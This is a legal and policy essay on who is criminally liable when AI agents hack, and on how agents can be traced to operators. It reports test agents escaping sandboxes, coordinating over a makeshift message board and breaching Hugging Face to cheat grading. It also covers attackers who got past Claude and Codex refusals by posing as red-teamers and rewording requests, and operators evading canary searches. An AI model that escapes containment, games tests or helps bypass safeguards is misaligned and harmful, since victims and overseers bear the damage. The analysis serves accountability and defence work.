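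An accessory need not know every detail of the crime. Hughes and Toulson describe the case of Maxwell, who guided a car full of attackers to a country inn in Northern Ireland. He knew that they planned violence, but not whether they would use guns, a bomb or fire. He was guilty because the bombing was within the range of crimes he had meant to assist. A director who tells an agent to "cripple their business" similarly has a range of harms in mind, and wiping the order records falls within it, but it would not if the director had only told the agent to copy a list.

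### Who is liable for the wiped records?

All these rules about accomplices assume that another person committed the further crime. If the agent is only the director's tool, then it was the director who wiped the records, and the court only needs to ask whether the director had the state of mind that the damage offence requires.

That makes conviction easier. Section 3 of Britain's Computer Misuse Act covers anyone who knowingly does an unauthorised act in relation to a computer and is reckless about whether it will impair the computer or its data. Doing an act includes causing it to be done. The director knew that the intrusion was unauthorised, so the prosecution would need to prove only that the director realised the agent might damage something and had no good reason to take that risk. An operator can therefore be worse off than someone who hires a human hacker. If the hacker wiped the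 records on their own initiative, the client would normally be an accessory to that crime only if the client had intended to encourage or assist it.

American law gives a similar result. In *AI Gone Rogue* (2026), Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish point to a CFAA offence that covers people who intentionally access a computer without authorisation and recklessly cause damage as a result. A less serious offence in the same subsection covers intentional unauthorised access that causes both damage and loss, whatever the person's state of mind about the damage.

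The best precedent is *United States v Morris* (1991). Robert Morris, a graduate student, released a program that copied itself from computer to computer to expose weak security. It spread much faster than he expected and crashed machines at universities and military sites. The appeal court upheld his conviction under an earlier version of the Act because the prosecution had to prove that he intended the unauthorised access, but not the damage. Like Morris, the director in Case B intended the access but misjudged what the software would do once inside.

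If the agent's target were a hospital, the director might even be guilty of manslaughter. Hughes and Toulson explain that under English law, someone who takes part in a dangerous crime can be guilty of manslaughter without having foreseen a death, if any reasonable person would have recognised a risk of some harm to another person and somebody died as a result. They make an exception for a death caused by an overwhelming event that nobody in the defendant's position could have contemplated. That exception would probably not apply if an agent shut down life-support machines in a hospital network it had orders to attack.

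### The Hugging Face intrusion

Case C is harder, because the director did not intend any access. The best-documented real example is the intrusion into Hugging Face in July 2026, in which OpenAI had both developed the models and operated the agents.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a test of the company's models' hacking skills on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent must exploit a software flaw to retrieve a hidden answer. The agents ran in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that were supposed to have no internet access. For the test, OpenAI had turned off some of the safeguards it gives customers, to measure what the models could do without them.

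The tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Agents stuck on these tasks escaped their sandboxes through a service that supplied software packages, and also used it as a message board to share discoveries. They then searched the internet for solutions. On 10 July an agent found login credentials that Hugging Face users had accidentally made public, and over the next three days the agents used them to get into Hugging Face's systems. They ran code on dozens of the company's servers and, according to OpenAI's technical report, downloaded four private code repositories.

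The agents were trying to cheat on a test. Most already had the hidden answer, but their written reasoning showed that they expected the grading software to check how they had found it. The software did not check this, so the break-in did not improve their scores. Some agents expressed doubts in their reasoning about whether the attack was allowed. One paused for this reason, then continued after another agent posted "GO" on the message board, while others refused to take part.

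Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity in its own systems on 19 July, connected it to Hugging Face the next day and announced its involvement on 21 July. OpenAI described the agents' behaviour as dangerous actions "that no human directed", and Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) listed among the main findings that the company had not known about the hack. The research organisation METR (2026) sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research to OpenAI for six days to examine some of the evidence, without payment from the company. They concentrated on the agents' behaviour between 7 and 13 July and did not examine the earlier incidents in training or how OpenAI conducted its own investigation.

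Those earlier incidents are the most important evidence on recklessness. Axios reported in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) that training may have accidentally reinforced some of the behaviour behind the intrusion. In late May, an internal team had seen cases of forbidden internet access and an agent using a message board. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym test. According to OpenAI's technical report, the on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop it. After an outage on 4 July, the company rebuilt the affected service and restarted the tests. It maintains that the leaders who handled the outage did not understand why the message board mattered.

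These facts could support an argument that somebody at OpenAI knew of a risk and took it. But they also show that knowledge of the risk was spread across several teams, and a person is reckless only about risks they are aware of. Senator Josh Hawley called OpenAI leaders' decisions "reckless" (Kapko, 2026, *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*), but a prosecutor would have to show what particular people had realised.

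### Why a prosecution would be difficult

Even proof of recklessness might not be enough. Cohen and colleagues argue that running a capable hacking model with its safeguards off and some connection to the outside world could be reckless under the CFAA. But in the offence they cite, recklessness applies only to the damage. The defendant must still have accessed the computer intentionally, and nobody at OpenAI intended to access Hugging Face's servers. *Morris* doesn't solve this problem, because Morris wrote his program to enter other people's computers. Britain's Computer Misuse Act presents the same problem, because it requires the person to know that the access or act is unauthorised.

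Leonard Bailey, a former head of the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit, told Johnson that he would not consider a CFAA charge for such hacks under the current statute. Others see more room for one. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate hearing that the published accounts of the incident would read like an indictment containing a confession if a reader replaced "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee". This comparison shows how serious the conduct was, but it also adds the missing element, which is intention. An agent has no intention that the law recognises, whereas an employee who broke into Hugging Face would have had one, and American law can often hold a company responsible for a crime that an employee commits for its benefit.

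The lawyer Elimu Kajunju argued to Johnson that only the first company to suffer such an incident could claim not to have known what its agents might do. By September 2026, Anthropic, Meta and Google had disclosed similar incidents. Repeated incidents make recklessness easier to prove, but knowing that agents sometimes escape is different from being practically certain that a particular agent will escape during a particular test. Even that certainty would still have to count as intent under a statute that requires intentional access.

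Federal officials had shown little interest in prosecuting by late September. ABC News' *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (2026), an Associated Press story published on 24 September, reported that the FBI had not announced any investigation. Its director, Kash Patel, told a congressional hearing that the bureau should use its resources against people who create models "for the specific purpose and with the intention to commit a criminal act". He added that the authorities could not punish people for lawfully creating something that a criminal then altered.

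Patel's remark fits Case A, where somebody wanted a crime, but would not cover Case C. His example, a lawful model in criminal hands, does not describe what happened at Hugging Face, where no criminal was involved. Attorney General Todd Blanche was less specific. He had no plans to regulate AI, but promised to investigate "if anyone associated with AI violates criminal law". That could include any offence that requires only recklessness, if a prosecutor can find one that applies.

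Civil claims have moved faster. The non-profit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI under California's computer access law on 29 September, according to Liu's *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (2026). It asked for a court order to keep OpenAI and its agents out of other people's systems, rather than for damages. California's attorney general filed a separate lawsuit in November, according to CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (2026).

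### Proposed offences for operators

Krook suggests making it a crime to knowingly bypass an AI model's safeguards. Prosecutors could then charge a person for using a jailbreak and would not have to prove what that person planned to do next. Krook acknowledges that this could burden people who jailbreak models for research. It would also let private companies decide what is criminal, because they choose whether their safeguards block a bomb recipe or a rude joke. The US Supreme Court raised a similar concern in *Van Buren v United States* (2021), when it refused to read the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act so broadly that ordinary breaches of computer-use policies would become crimes.

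The law could limit the offence to people who bypass a safeguard to commit or assist a crime. This would help with failed plans where a charge of attempt is uncertain, such as an order that the model refuses even after a jailbreak. It would not cover Case C, because the director bypassed no safeguards. It is also unclear whether it would apply to OpenAI, which was entitled to turn off its own safeguards.

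Krook compares an operator to the keeper of an escaped animal under Britain's Animals Act 1971 as part of his case for strict liability where the risks are common knowledge. He suggests that the operator's liability should depend on whether they knew the agent was dangerous. The Act is stricter about some animals. A tiger's keeper is liable for the damage it does even if they did not know that tigers are dangerous, while a dog's keeper is generally liable without fault only if they knew of its dangerous characteristics. More importantly, the Act makes keepers pay compensation but does not make them criminals.

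Jack Nelson, a security executive and lawyer at the software company Ivanti, also used a tiger to explain the recent hacks. He told ABC News that an owner who leaves the cage unlocked is responsible because they knew what the tiger might do. This is an argument about fault, whereas under strict criminal liability an owner who had fitted three good locks would also be guilty if the tiger escaped.

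The main objection to strict criminal liability is that it punishes people who did nothing wrong. A conviction condemns someone as well as costing them money, and they may lose a job or a visa because of it. In *Sweet v Parsley* (1969), a teacher had let rooms in a farmhouse to tenants who smoked cannabis there without her knowledge. A court convicted her of being concerned in the management of premises used for smoking cannabis. The House of Lords quashed the conviction, holding that judges should presume a crime requires a guilty mind unless Parliament has indicated otherwise. An operator whose carefully supervised agent finds an unknown flaw and breaks into a website is in much the same position as the teacher.

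Supporters of strict liability can reply that it makes people more careful and spares the victim's side from having to prove what happened inside a complicated system. Those are good reasons for making operators pay compensation but weaker reasons for convicting them, especially when millions of people use agents for ordinary errands. If a risk is common knowledge, most operators who ignore it are already reckless or at least negligent, so the additional people convicted under strict liability would mainly be those who took proper care.

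A legislature could soften the rule by giving a defence to operators who took reasonable precautions. Britain already has a similar defence for companies. If someone acting for a company pays a bribe on its behalf, the company is guilty of failing to prevent bribery unless it can prove that it had adequate procedures. Such a defence would suit a business that runs hundreds of agents better than an individual who uses one to book a holiday.

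An offence of reckless deployment would fit Case C best. It would cover an operator who knew of a serious risk that an agent would commit a crime, ran it without good reason, and caused the harm they had risked. Krook lists recklessness among the possible grounds for holding users liable. Alston & Bird says evidence such as ignored warnings, disabled safety controls, repeated signs of unauthorised behaviour, and permissions the operator knew to be excessive could count against an operator under existing law. Such evidence would also be relevant to the new offence. The director in Case C would be guilty if the agent had already broken into two other companies that month and they had run it again, but not if it had always stuck to public websites.

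The word "unjustified" would matter because some risky uses of agents are worthwhile. A company can't find out whether a model can hack without letting it try, and an offence that discouraged such tests could make AI more dangerous. The company would still need to justify the particular risk it took, including its decision to continue after a warning. Cohen and colleagues advise companies to record their reasons for turning off any safeguard, since a documented risk analysis can be an effective defence. The document would also prove that the company knew about the risk, so it would help only a company that had responded sensibly.

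A recklessness standard also has the drawback of favouring operators who know little about their agents, because they may honestly fail to notice a danger that an expert would see. Wilful blindness would cover those who deliberately avoided finding out. A negligence standard would cover the rest, but it would expose inexperienced users to prosecution for misunderstanding a technology that has surprised its own developers. Ordering these users to compensate the victim is fairer than giving them a criminal record.

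## How can an agent's actions be traced to the person behind it?

A court can convict the sales director in Case A only if somebody can show that the director sent the agent. The rival's computers are unlikely to contain evidence of this. Several organisations hold relevant records, but usually none of them can identify the director on its own.

### Why the evidence is split

The rival's server logs may show the internet addresses the agent connected from, the passwords it tried and the files it opened. They do not show which company's model the agent was using, let alone whose account was billed for it.

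For each call to its model, the provider can record the input and output text, the time, the account and the session (a continuous run of calls, such as a conversation or a job). But as Chocron and colleagues explain, it cannot see the agent's tools, the computer the agent runs on or what the agent does to other people's systems. A provider may have a huge number of sessions running at once, so if someone complains that "somebody's agent broke into our server on Tuesday night", it has no efficient way to find the right session.

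Chocron and colleagues call the missing step agent attribution, which means linking an AI agent's actions to the account or person that deployed it. Investigators can already do this one case at a time by gathering platform records, network logs and payment trails, and using legal powers to get from one organisation's records to the next. Human hackers create the same difficulty, and the researchers accept that existing methods are good enough for a single incident. They worry about volume, because one operator can run many agents at once and every incident needs its own investigation across several organisations. Even in the Hugging Face intrusion, the link to OpenAI emerged only when the two companies' separate investigations came together.

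### The canary protocol

Chocron and colleagues propose tracing agents with canaries, which are pieces of distinctive content. An authorised body puts a canary where an agent will read it, then asks model providers whether it has appeared in their logs. This works without the operator's cooperation because an agent that relies on a hosted model has to send the model much of what it reads so that the model can generate the agent's next action.

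The authorised body could be a police force, a platform's abuse team or an infrastructure company. Under the proposal, providers would check who was making each request, limit the number of requests and keep a record for auditors. Suppose the director's agent returns to the rival's server every night to copy new entries in the customer list, and the rival reports this to the police. The protocol would then have four steps:

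1. The police work out what the agent reads and plant signals there. They might add a file to the folder that the agent visits and set the server to record when something opens it.
2. They send the signals to each participating provider, along with a short period around the time when the agent opened the file. The period has to be long enough to allow for delays and for clocks that disagree.
3. Each provider searches the sessions that were active in that period and ranks those that contain enough of the signals. The search runs inside the provider, so the police do not get to read unrelated sessions.
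4. The provider reviews the matches. It can warn the account holder, suspend the account, or pass the candidates to the police under whatever legal process applies.

Getting the agent to read the signals may be the hardest part. If the agent is chatting with the victim of a scam, the authorised body can take over the victim's side of the conversation and reply when it likes. An agent that breaks into servers may accept no messages, so investigators have to predict where it will go next. It might return to the same server, work through a company's employees in order, or prefer a certain type of organisation. If investigators guess wrong, the agent won't read the signals and the search will find nothing.

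### Lexical and semantic canaries

A lexical canary is a distinctive sequence of characters that the provider finds by searching its logs. Chocron and colleagues give the example of the reference code "RMA-7T4Q19" in a support message. A long random code is very unlikely to appear in somebody else's session by chance, so a match is strong evidence that the provider has found the right session.

Any sufficiently long passage that the agent read can serve the same purpose if no other session contained it during the period. A victim who planted nothing may therefore still have text to search for, such as a few lines of the stolen customer list. This works only if the agent sent those lines to the model rather than just copying the file.

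A lexical canary is useful only if it reaches the model intact. Speech recognition software may transcribe a code incorrectly, an agent may summarise a page before passing it on, and a malicious operator may alter the text. A semantic canary is more robust because it is a meaning, style, function or structure that does not depend on exact words. In a phone call it might be the caller's anger or the way they frame a problem, and on a web page it might be the page's layout or purpose. The provider looks for these properties with a classifier, a program trained to recognise them.

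A single semantic canary, such as anger, cannot identify anyone because many callers are angry, so the protocol uses a combination of signals. The authorised body lists possible signals, picks *k* of them at random, and reveals its choice only to the providers it asks. A session matches if the provider detects at least *m* of the *k* signals. In the experiments, the list for conversations had 30 signals, which gives 142,506 ways to choose five.

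Raising *m* reduces false matches but makes the search more likely to miss the right conversation. Suppose each of five signals appears by chance in one ordinary conversation in ten, independently of the others. About 41% of ordinary conversations would contain at least one signal, but only 0.9% would contain at least three, and about one in 100,000 would contain all five. Requiring all five would almost eliminate false matches, but the search would fail whenever the classifier missed a single signal. Real signals tend to occur together (an angry caller is more likely to repeat a complaint, for example), so only experiments can show the actual error rates.

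### What the experiments found

Chocron and colleagues tested semantic canaries in three settings. They used a language model to generate 200,000 twelve-turn conversations, then rewrote some of the user's turns to include the signals. They also added signals to web pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. For the "cyber" setting, they put signals in specially made websites, where an agent they built attempted fifteen hacking challenges. The results below are for five signals.

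| Setting | Signals needed for a match | Marked items recovered | False matches | Recovered when the operator knew the list of possible signals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 4 of 5 | 96.9% | 10.6% | 93.9% |
| Conversations | 3 of 5 | 96.4% | 1.5% | 19.2% |
| Cyber sessions | 4 of 5 | 96.4% | 3.6% | 71.4% |

False matches are unmarked items that matched anyway. The last column shows results for operators who tried to avoid detection and knew all the possible signals, but not which five the authorised body had picked. Recovery barely changed for web pages, which tend to repeat the same information in several places, but it fell sharply for conversations. With five signals, the protocol would find most scammers who took no precautions but miss most of those who had studied it.

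The search worked better with more signals. In a test with nine, it still recovered 84.7% of marked conversations from operators who knew the list of signals. Avoiding detection also made the agents worse at their work, because the signals are part of the information they need. In separate runs of the hacking challenges with six signals, operators' countermeasures cut the agent's success rate from 39% to 17%, though a criminal might accept that loss to avoid prison.

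The figures for cyber sessions are the least certain. Their false-match rate comes from only 150 unmarked sessions, so one more false match would raise it by about 0.7 percentage points. In both the cyber and web tests, the marked items were longer than the unmarked ones, which gave the classifier more chances to find a signal. The researchers did not compare texts of equal length or test the protocol on a real provider's logs.

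Lexical canaries did better against operators who did not interfere. The search found every code that reached the model, so the only difficulty was placing the code where it would reach the model. Visible text worked better than hidden parts of a page.

### Why a match is a lead and not proof

A false-match rate of 1.5% can produce many false matches because it applies to every innocent session in the search. Suppose a provider has 100,000 conversations running at the relevant time, and one of them belongs to a scammer. The search would probably flag the scammer's conversation, along with about 1,500 innocent ones. A flagged conversation picked at random would have roughly a 1 in 1,500 chance of being the scammer's. If the scammer was using a different provider, every flagged conversation would belong to an innocent person.

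A prosecutor could badly mislead a jury with these figures. The test wrongly flags 1.5% of innocent sessions, but this does not mean that a flagged customer is 98.5% likely to be guilty. Statisticians call this mistake the prosecutor's fallacy.

The provider could apply a stricter rule. When Chocron and colleagues used nine signals and required six of them, the false-match rate for conversations fell to 0.20%, which would be 200 innocent sessions in this example, but the search recovered only 79.0% of the marked conversations.

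A second test would help much more if its errors were independent of the first's. Suppose the authorised body planted new signals later in the same conversation, and the error rates stayed at 1.5% and 96.4%.

| Tests passed | Innocent sessions still flagged, on average | Chance that the scammer's session is still flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,500 | 96.4% |
| 2 | 22.5 | 92.9% |
| 3 | 0.3 | 89.6% |

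Even a session that passed all three tests would have only about a 73% chance of being the scammer's. That would justify a closer look by the provider, but it is well short of proof beyond reasonable doubt.

The table also overstates the benefit of repeating canary tests, because the results are unlikely to be independent. An innocent customer who writes long, angry messages about refunds may match the second time for the same reason as the first. It would be better for the provider to check whether the session produced the messages that the victim received or, in a hacking case, whether the commands in its log match those in the victim's log second by second. Hardly any innocent session would match this closely, though an operator could defeat the check by altering the agent's messages on their way out. Software could make the comparison first, so that nobody would have to read 1,500 strangers'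 conversations.

Websites can also help identify which agent system visited them. Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Agent Are You?*, sent six agent systems to a website they had built and recorded each system's request timing, technical connection details, and how it clicked, typed and moved the mouse. A simple classifier using all this information identified the system correctly every time. It also distinguished the agents from human visitors and traditional web crawlers.

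This kind of fingerprint could help investigators decide which provider to ask first, but it identifies the software, not the customer. Three of the six systems were open-source programs that can work with different companies' models, so identifying one of those might not even reveal the provider. Perfect accuracy on one purpose-built website also doesn't reliably predict accuracy on the open web, where agents do many different jobs and some operators disguise them.

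### When the provider finds the agent first

A provider can discover a harmful agent without hearing from a victim. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected an espionage campaign that used Claude Code, according to its report *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). The operators had told Claude that they worked for cybersecurity firms and were testing defences, and they had divided the attack into tasks that each looked legitimate, but their sustained activity eventually led to their detection. Over the next ten days, Anthropic worked out the extent of the operation, banned accounts as it found them, warned affected organisations and shared information with the authorities.

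The investigators estimated that Claude carried out 80 to 90% of the tactical work independently, at up to several operations per second. The operators chose the targets and approved the most important steps, such as moving from reconnaissance to a break-in, using stolen passwords and deciding what data to take. In one illustrative sequence, Claude spends one to four hours finding a flaw and preparing to exploit it, and a human then spends two to ten minutes reviewing the results and approving the attack.

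The victims could not have found this out from their own servers, because an operator's approval goes only to the agent. But Anthropic could see only what the group did with Claude. It labelled the group GTG-1002, which is enough for banning accounts, but it named no individuals, and a criminal court needs a defendant. It also did not publish the evidence connecting the group to the Chinese state.

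Banning an account is easier than identifying its user. Anthropic's investigators work out who is responsible "where the evidence allows", according to the company's *Threat Intelligence* page, which lists banning the accounts as a separate step. In another study, Anthropic analysed 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. These may not represent 832 people, since one person can open several accounts and a group can share one.

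Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) came closer to identifying individuals. It linked a campaign against Ukrainian and other European targets to a group that included a Russian speaker with the online name "JackPoterz", whose methods and targets were consistent with Russian state espionage. People can still make security mistakes when they use an AI agent. For example, another operator, "frkoo", had exposed the internet address of one of their own servers and the access codes for several Telegram bots.

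Anthropic found that AI has made an attack's sophistication an unreliable guide to who was responsible. Investigators used to treat sophistication as a sign of a skilled or well-funded group, but one person with an agent can now run a campaign that until recently would have needed a team.

### Thin identity

Canaries help only after somebody has noticed a harmful agent. An alternative is to connect agents to people in advance. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) call this "thin identity", a link between every action an AI takes and a human who is responsible for it. They compare it to "know your customer" rules, which require banks to establish who their customers are so that the authorities can detect fraud and money laundering. Thin identity is enough to hold an operator responsible. The more ambitious "thick identity" would tell AI agents apart by their goals, so that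 the law could punish or reward the agents themselves.

Arbel and colleagues imagine someone in 2030 who asks an AI assistant to speed up their home internet. The assistant starts seventeen copies of itself, consults another company's model and brings in cheap open-source agents. Three months later, the FBI arrives because the home network has been using a defence contractor's connection. The open-source agents no longer exist, and nobody admits to running the agent that approved the connection. Even people who meant no harm have a reason to make their agents hard to trace, because they may be liable for what the agents do. Starting another copy of an agent is also far easier than stealing an identity or setting up a shell company.

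One proposed solution is the "A-corp", a company that humans own and AI agents run. A public register would list its owners, and its agents would present a digital certificate whenever they acted for it. An agent could give its sub-agents credentials with narrower permissions, such as spending up to $100. Investigators could then follow the credentials from a sub-agent back to the company and its owners.

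This would work well for payments and contracts, because the other party can refuse to deal with an agent that has no certificate. An intruder, however, does not need the victim to accept its credentials. Arbel and colleagues think voluntary adoption will not be enough and discuss making A-corps compulsory, but a person willing to steal a customer list may also ignore that law. A legal requirement would be more effective if banks, phone companies and cloud providers refused to serve unidentified agents, since a thief's agent may need their services.

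### Identifiers for agents

Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024) had proposed a simpler form of identification two years earlier, in *IDs for AI Systems*. They suggested giving each instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session, its own ID, just as every aircraft has its own tail number. The ID would contain a unique identifier and other information, which might include the company running the system, any earlier incidents, and the IDs of agents that the instance had created or that had created it.

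In one example from Chan and colleagues, a user tells an agent to make scam calls, and the agent creates sub-agents with several AI companies. The phone company stores each sub-agent's ID with the record of its calls. When victims complain, the police follow the IDs back to the original agent and its user, if necessary with a warrant for the AI companies' logs. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that the police might be able to trace the calls through internet addresses anyway, in which case the IDs would mainly save time.

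They also warn that a criminal's agent could pretend to be somebody else's, and that the innocent user might lack the expertise to prove the deception. They therefore advise investigators not to treat an ID as the only evidence or as conclusive. Users could also lend their IDs, and people who run their own agents might not have IDs. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) adds that attackers could steal IDs or use them to target particular agents and their users.

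Companies have since adopted much more limited methods. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet, has a working group on how automated visitors should identify themselves to websites. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) describes the group's draft method. The agent signs each request with a secret key and gives a web address where the website can find the matching public key. If the signature matches that key, the website knows the request came from someone who holds the secret key.

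Meunier and Major stress that a valid signature "says nothing about who operates the Agent". Signing is optional, and they designed the method for honest agents that want websites to recognise them. The charter of the IETF's *Web Bot Auth* group excludes verifying the end user's identity. If the sales director used an agent whose provider signed its requests, the rival would learn who the provider was but not which customer sent the agent. That would still help the police, because they would not have to ask every provider.

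Among the 30 agents in their 2025 index, Staufer and colleagues found that only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests. Seven published stable names and internet addresses that a website could check, while six looked to websites like an ordinary person using Chrome. Google has since started to sign some requests, but it calls the system experimental and advises websites to keep using older checks as well, according to documentation quoted by Search Engine Journal. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* judged it too early to tell whether identity systems for agents would be effective or practical at scale.

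Some engineers object to identifying the sender. *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026) proposes a way for websites to separate wanted from unwanted agents without linking a request to a specific sender. This would protect privacy but leave a victim with less to give the police. The privacy concern is reasonable, because a database that connects every agent to a person would be valuable to criminals and repressive governments. The canary protocol has an advantage here because it requires nothing from ordinary users until an authorised body starts a search.

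### From an account to a person

An operator can avoid the provider's logs by running an open-weight model on their own computer. A planted signal would still reach the model, but the only record of it might be on the operator's machine. Chocron and colleagues exclude agents run this way from their protocol. They include open-weight models that people use through a hosting company, because the host has accounts and can keep logs. An operator who rents a server to run the model leaves payment and connection records with the server's owner, although those records may not show what the agent did.

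Chocron and colleagues argue that even sophisticated criminals often use hosted models because these are convenient and more capable. The espionage campaign and the Mexican intrusions support this, but known cases are probably a biased sample. Providers find misuse in their own logs and publish some of it, whereas nobody has comparable logs for models that people run themselves. The argument will also weaken if open-weight models become good enough for most crimes.

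Even when a search finds the right account, its owner may be another victim. Anthropic describes hackers who stole companies' API keys, the codes that let software use an AI account. They used one of these keys for about three weeks to attack other organisations. A canary search during that time could have found the correct session but led the police to the key's owner. Resold accounts cause a similar problem, because the person who opened the account may know nothing about the buyer's plans. The provider's records could still help if they showed when the unusual activity began and where the thief connected from.

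An account in the right name is not enough to prove who instructed an agent. Suppose a sales director gave the order through the firm's account, and twelve people in the sales team knew the password. The provider could give the police a record of the session, the firm's name and perhaps the internet address of its office. The police would still have to prove who typed the order, using evidence such as login records, the director's laptop and colleagues' testimony. If whoever typed it lives in a country that will not cooperate, the police may know who it was and still be unable to bring that person to court.

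Finding the director would not show what the director wanted. A perfect search would lead to the same account in all four versions of the theft, because the agent belonged to the director in each. That includes Case C, where nobody wanted a break-in, and Case D, where a third party hijacked the agent.

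## What proves what the operator wanted?

Once the police know that the agent belonged to the sales director, they still have to work out what the director wanted it to do. Nobody can observe another person's intention, so courts infer it from what the person said and did. *The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay) illustrates this with *Morissette v. United States* (1952). Morissette collected spent bomb casings from an Air Force range and sold them as scrap. He said he thought the Air Force had abandoned them. The US Supreme Court held that the prosecution had to prove criminal intent, which juries ordinarily infer from the circumstances.

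In one respect, an AI agent makes the prosecutor's job easier than an ordinary tool would. The operator has to put the goal into words, and software often stores those words. Cisco's security research group, Talos, has collected many prompt logs that programs such as Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini left on the computers that ran them.

### What the operator asked for

A prompt is the best evidence when it describes the crime. The prompt "Get into their system and copy the customer list" shows both what the operator wanted and how the agent was to get it. The American rule against hearsay excludes many statements made outside court, but it does not stop prosecutors from using a defendant's own words against them.

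The closest precedent is the case of Michael Coscia, a commodities trader who in 2011 used an ordinary trading program to place a small order he wanted to fill on one side of the market and large orders on the other. The large orders moved the price in his favour, and the program cancelled them within a fraction of a second. American law calls this spoofing, which means making a bid or offer while intending to cancel it before anyone accepts. Traders lawfully cancel orders all the time, so the case depended on whether Coscia already intended to cancel the large orders when he placed them.

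The programmer who wrote the software testified that Coscia had asked for something that would act "like a decoy" and pump the market. The design matched that request, because the software cancelled the large orders if anyone began to fill them. The trading records matched it too. On the Chicago exchange, fewer than one in a thousand large orders led to a trade, compared with about a third of the small ones. A jury convicted Coscia, and the federal appeal court in Chicago upheld the conviction in *United States v. Coscia* (2017).

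When an operator gives the same request to an AI agent, there is no programmer to testify, but the prompt log can serve as evidence instead. The design is less useful as evidence than it was in Coscia's case, because he had asked for software that cancelled orders, whereas an AI agent works out much of its own method. If the director's agent broke in through a particular flaw, that does not show that the director knew about the flaw or wanted the agent to use it.

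Standing instructions can be harder to interpret than a prompt, because they describe how the agent should behave in general. In February 2026, an agent called MJ Rathbun offered a code change to Matplotlib, a popular program for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected it. The agent then published a blog post that attacked his character and accused him of prejudice against AI.

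The operator later came forward anonymously and released the agent's instruction file. The file contained instructions to have strong opinions, stand its ground and push back against people who tried to intimidate it, but also not to be an "asshole". It did not mention Shambaugh or include any instruction to retaliate against anyone. The operator denied ordering the post or reading it before publication, and said they usually told the agent to answer comments without asking first.

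If all this is true, the operator wanted a combative agent and took little interest in what it did. That is some evidence of recklessness but not of an intention to attack Shambaugh. The account may be incomplete, because an anonymous operator can choose which files to release. The operator was also unsure where some lines in the instruction file came from, since the agent could edit it. The provider's records could settle some of these doubts, because software normally sends the standing instructions to the model along with the task. Investigators could compare versions from before and after the rejection, and check whether the operator sent any message about Shambaugh in between.

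Tool permissions show what the operator made possible, and they are most revealing when the operator had to take extra steps to grant them. A director who accepted a program's default settings may not have known that the agent could run commands on other computers. A director doing market research would have more trouble explaining why they installed password-cracking software, routed the agent's traffic through another country and turned off the requests for human approval. Each choice might have a lawful reason, so a court would compare the permissions with the job the director claims to have given the agent.

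### What the operator did later

Evidence of intention also has to concern the right person at the right time. The Singapore Court of Appeal considered which person and what time mattered in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), a civil case between a trading firm, B2C2, and a cryptocurrency exchange, Quoine. B2C2 used a program that would quote 10 bitcoin for one ether if it lacked enough market data. A fault at Quoine cut off the normal prices. The program then sold ether at about 250 times the market rate, and Quoine reversed the trades. When B2C2 sued, Quoine argued that the contracts were void because B2C2 knew that the buyers were making a mistake.

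B2C2's program had no knowledge in the legal sense, so the majority considered what its programmer knew from when he wrote the program until the trades took place. He had neither expected buyers to trade at that price by mistake nor tried to take advantage of them, so B2C2 won. Lord Mance, dissenting, would have asked what an honest and reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades, and he considered the mistake obvious.

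The majority's approach suits a program that does exactly what its programmer specified. It fits an AI agent less well, because the company that trained the model knows nothing about the director's plans, and the director did not program the model. When an operator orders a crime, it is natural to look at what the operator knew. When the operator knew it also matters, because many operators receive progress reports and can change the agent's instructions while it works.

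Suppose that in Case C the agent reports, "I got into their customer database and am reading the order histories." If the director replies "keep going", they have now chosen the break-in, though the reply would not prove that they had wanted it from the start. In the English case *Fagan v Metropolitan Police Commissioner* (1969), a driver who may have stopped on a police officer's foot by accident then deliberately left the car there. The court upheld his conviction for assault because he formed the intention while the act was continuing. A director who lets a break-in continue after learning about it is in a similar position.

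Silence is more ambiguous, because people often ignore notifications. The prosecution would need evidence that the director had opened the report, such as a login record or a later message that referred to it. An immediate order to stop would help the defence, unless the director gave it only after hearing from the police.

What the director does with the list can also help to separate Case A from Case C. A director who phones the people on it and offers each a price just below the rival's probably knows that the information is private. But this only shows what the director knew at the time of the calls, which may have been days after the break-in. Drafting the sales calls before the agent started would be stronger evidence of an order. Failing to use the list proves little, because the director may have lost their nerve or run out of time.

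### Claims of a security test

An operator can also write prompts that make a crime look lawful. OALABS Research's *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies* describes an attacker who did this repeatedly in early 2026. The attacker had installed the agents on someone else's server, whose owner discovered the intrusion, copied the attacker's working directory and gave it to the researchers. The directory contained more than 1,000 agent sessions and evidence of break-ins at at least 14 companies.

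Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* describes an amateur who gave vague orders such as "recon this". Claude did most of the rest, including finding weaknesses, writing code to exploit them and collecting data. The attacker claimed to be doing security research or an authorised "red team" exercise, in which a company pays experts to attack it so it can improve its defences. Claude flagged only nine policy violations and Codex one, and the attacker got past most of them by rewording the request.

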